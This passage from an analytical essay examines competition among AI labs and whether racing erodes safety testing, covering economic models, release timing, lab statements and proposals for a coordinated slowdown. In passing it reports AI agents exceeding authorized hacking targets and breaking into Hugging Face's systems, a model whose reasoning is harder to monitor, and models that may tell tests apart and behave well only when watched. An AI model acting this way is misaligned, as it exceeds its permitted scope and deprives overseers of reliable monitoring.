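Economists have a different account, which leaves out safety and holds that firms do more research when a race is close. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues model industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. A firm's research effort depends on how much extra profit it would make by moving up a step.

Suppose a leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing. If competition is mild, level firms earn 4 each, so pulling ahead is worth 6 and catching up is worth 4. If fierce competition cuts that to 1 each, pulling ahead is worth 9 and catching up only 1. Fierce competition therefore pushes level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. In data on British companies from 1973 to 1994, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased.

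In the model, a leader can't get more than one step ahead, because the laggard copies its older technology. That is fairly close to what has happened with coding agents. But the model also implies that a firm already one step ahead has no reason to innovate, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 while it was ahead on hard terminal tasks. Fierce competition also didn't discourage Google, Meta and SpaceX, which all spent heavily to catch up. Perhaps they value a coding agent for their own research, a benefit that isn't counted in the profits from selling it.

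The two models are compatible. When labs are about level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in September, one model predicts more research and the other predicts less safety. A lab could also do more research and just as much testing, so faster progress isn't itself evidence of carelessness.

### What the record shows about pressure

The timing of major model releases is weak evidence that labs are racing each other. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February, and GPT-6 Astra followed Fable 5.1 by two days in September. But Anthropic released seven major models from January to October and OpenAI released six, so some releases could fall close together by chance. If the dates were random, at least two of OpenAI's releases would fall within two days of one of Anthropic's about 15% of the time.

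Competition can also delay a release. Reuters reported that Google delayed its flagship by two months over the summer because it was still trailing competitors.

Statements from the labs are better evidence of pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since stopping alone would only change who leads. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and linked the cut to competitive pressure. The *Financial Times* report is the most direct evidence that rivalry affects testing, but it is old and relies on anonymous sources.

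The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions for defenders within weeks.

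The safety results OpenAI published were mostly good. In a test with a difficult or impossible hacking task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, so there is less chance of catching the model planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI said it took this decline seriously but still released the model.

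OpenAI released a model with a known monitoring problem, as a lab under pressure might, but it also restricted the model's most dangerous features, which suggests some caution. We can't tell whether rivalry made the difference without knowing whether OpenAI would have waited to fix the problem if Fable 5.1 hadn't just come out.

Some decisions don't fit the simple version of the race model. OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*, just after Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic ahead. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, so pulling Astra set it back less. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when its public models trailed OpenAI's on terminal tasks. Google, which had been behind for months, released Gemini 4 Argon with what thezvi's *AI #190* calls a robust safety report.

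OpenAI also reports that work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. The growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That embarrassing accident seems to have influenced OpenAI's safety work more than the close race did.

When labs release models quickly, outside reviews fall behind, whatever the reason for the speed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on that model generally clear. On May 8, after Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7, METR published a review of Anthropic's case on the risks of automated AI research. The review found that the case didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the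 case overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic has promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models hadn't reached that point, as Rodriguez explains. By early November, METR's estimate of the speedup was about that high, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably passed the threshold. More time wouldn't solve every problem with testing, though. A November study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests. A model that can do this might behave well only when it is being tested.

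### Can the labs slow down together?

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Within three weeks, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

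Labs would act this way if each wanted everyone to slow down but would lose by going first. They would also act this way if their calls for a slowdown were mostly public relations, or if the leaders wanted rules that would keep rivals behind them. A lab's willingness to accept an outside check that it can't control would be a better test of its sincerity than an essay calling for a slowdown.

Amodei made a more specific proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait is aimed directly at the feedback loop between coding agents and AI research. Its midpoint, 75 days, is about two-thirds of the time METR's time horizon currently takes to double.

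No lab is likely to wait alone. The median lead on coding tests has lasted 30 days, so a lab that waited two or three times as long would probably lose first place. If every frontier lab waited, the order wouldn't have to change.

A shared limit requires a way to measure progress, including on unreleased models. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is simple to calculate, but a base model hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much better coding agent.

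Thezvi reports that a White House accord, which its signatories called "morally binding", allowed the AI labs to meet and agree on safety standards and called for evaluators inside the labs.

### The case for close competition

Close competition has benefits that would be partly lost if the race slowed. In September alone, the price of top performance on one hard coding test fell by about 90%. Competition also keeps any one company from controlling the strongest AI. That matters more if the loop is powerful, since a lab with a large lead could use its AI to extend it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a large lead lets the winner be careful, but the model doesn't account for what the winner does with its power afterward.

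Evenly matched labs may also find it easier to agree on pacing. Neither has to give up a lead, and cheating gains little because the other can catch up within about a month. This holds as long as leads stay short, but if a month's head start on self-improving AI became decisive, labs would be strongly tempted to cheat. The evidence so far doesn't show that being close matters much, since SpaceX backed Amodei's call while it was still well behind. Labs can cooperate when doing so doesn't weaken their competitive position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, joined five other companies in urging a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Any pact on pacing would also have to account for Chinese labs, one of which took first place on a hard terminal test in November.

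Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much the speed of the race matters. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital that takes three years to approve a new system won't approve one faster just because a model came out two months early. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits METR's results on judgment.

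Their argument is strongest for the economy as a whole. It applies less to the labs, which adopt their own tools almost immediately and can rearrange their work around them. It also applies less to hacking, since an attacker with a more capable model doesn't have to wait for the victim's organization to change.
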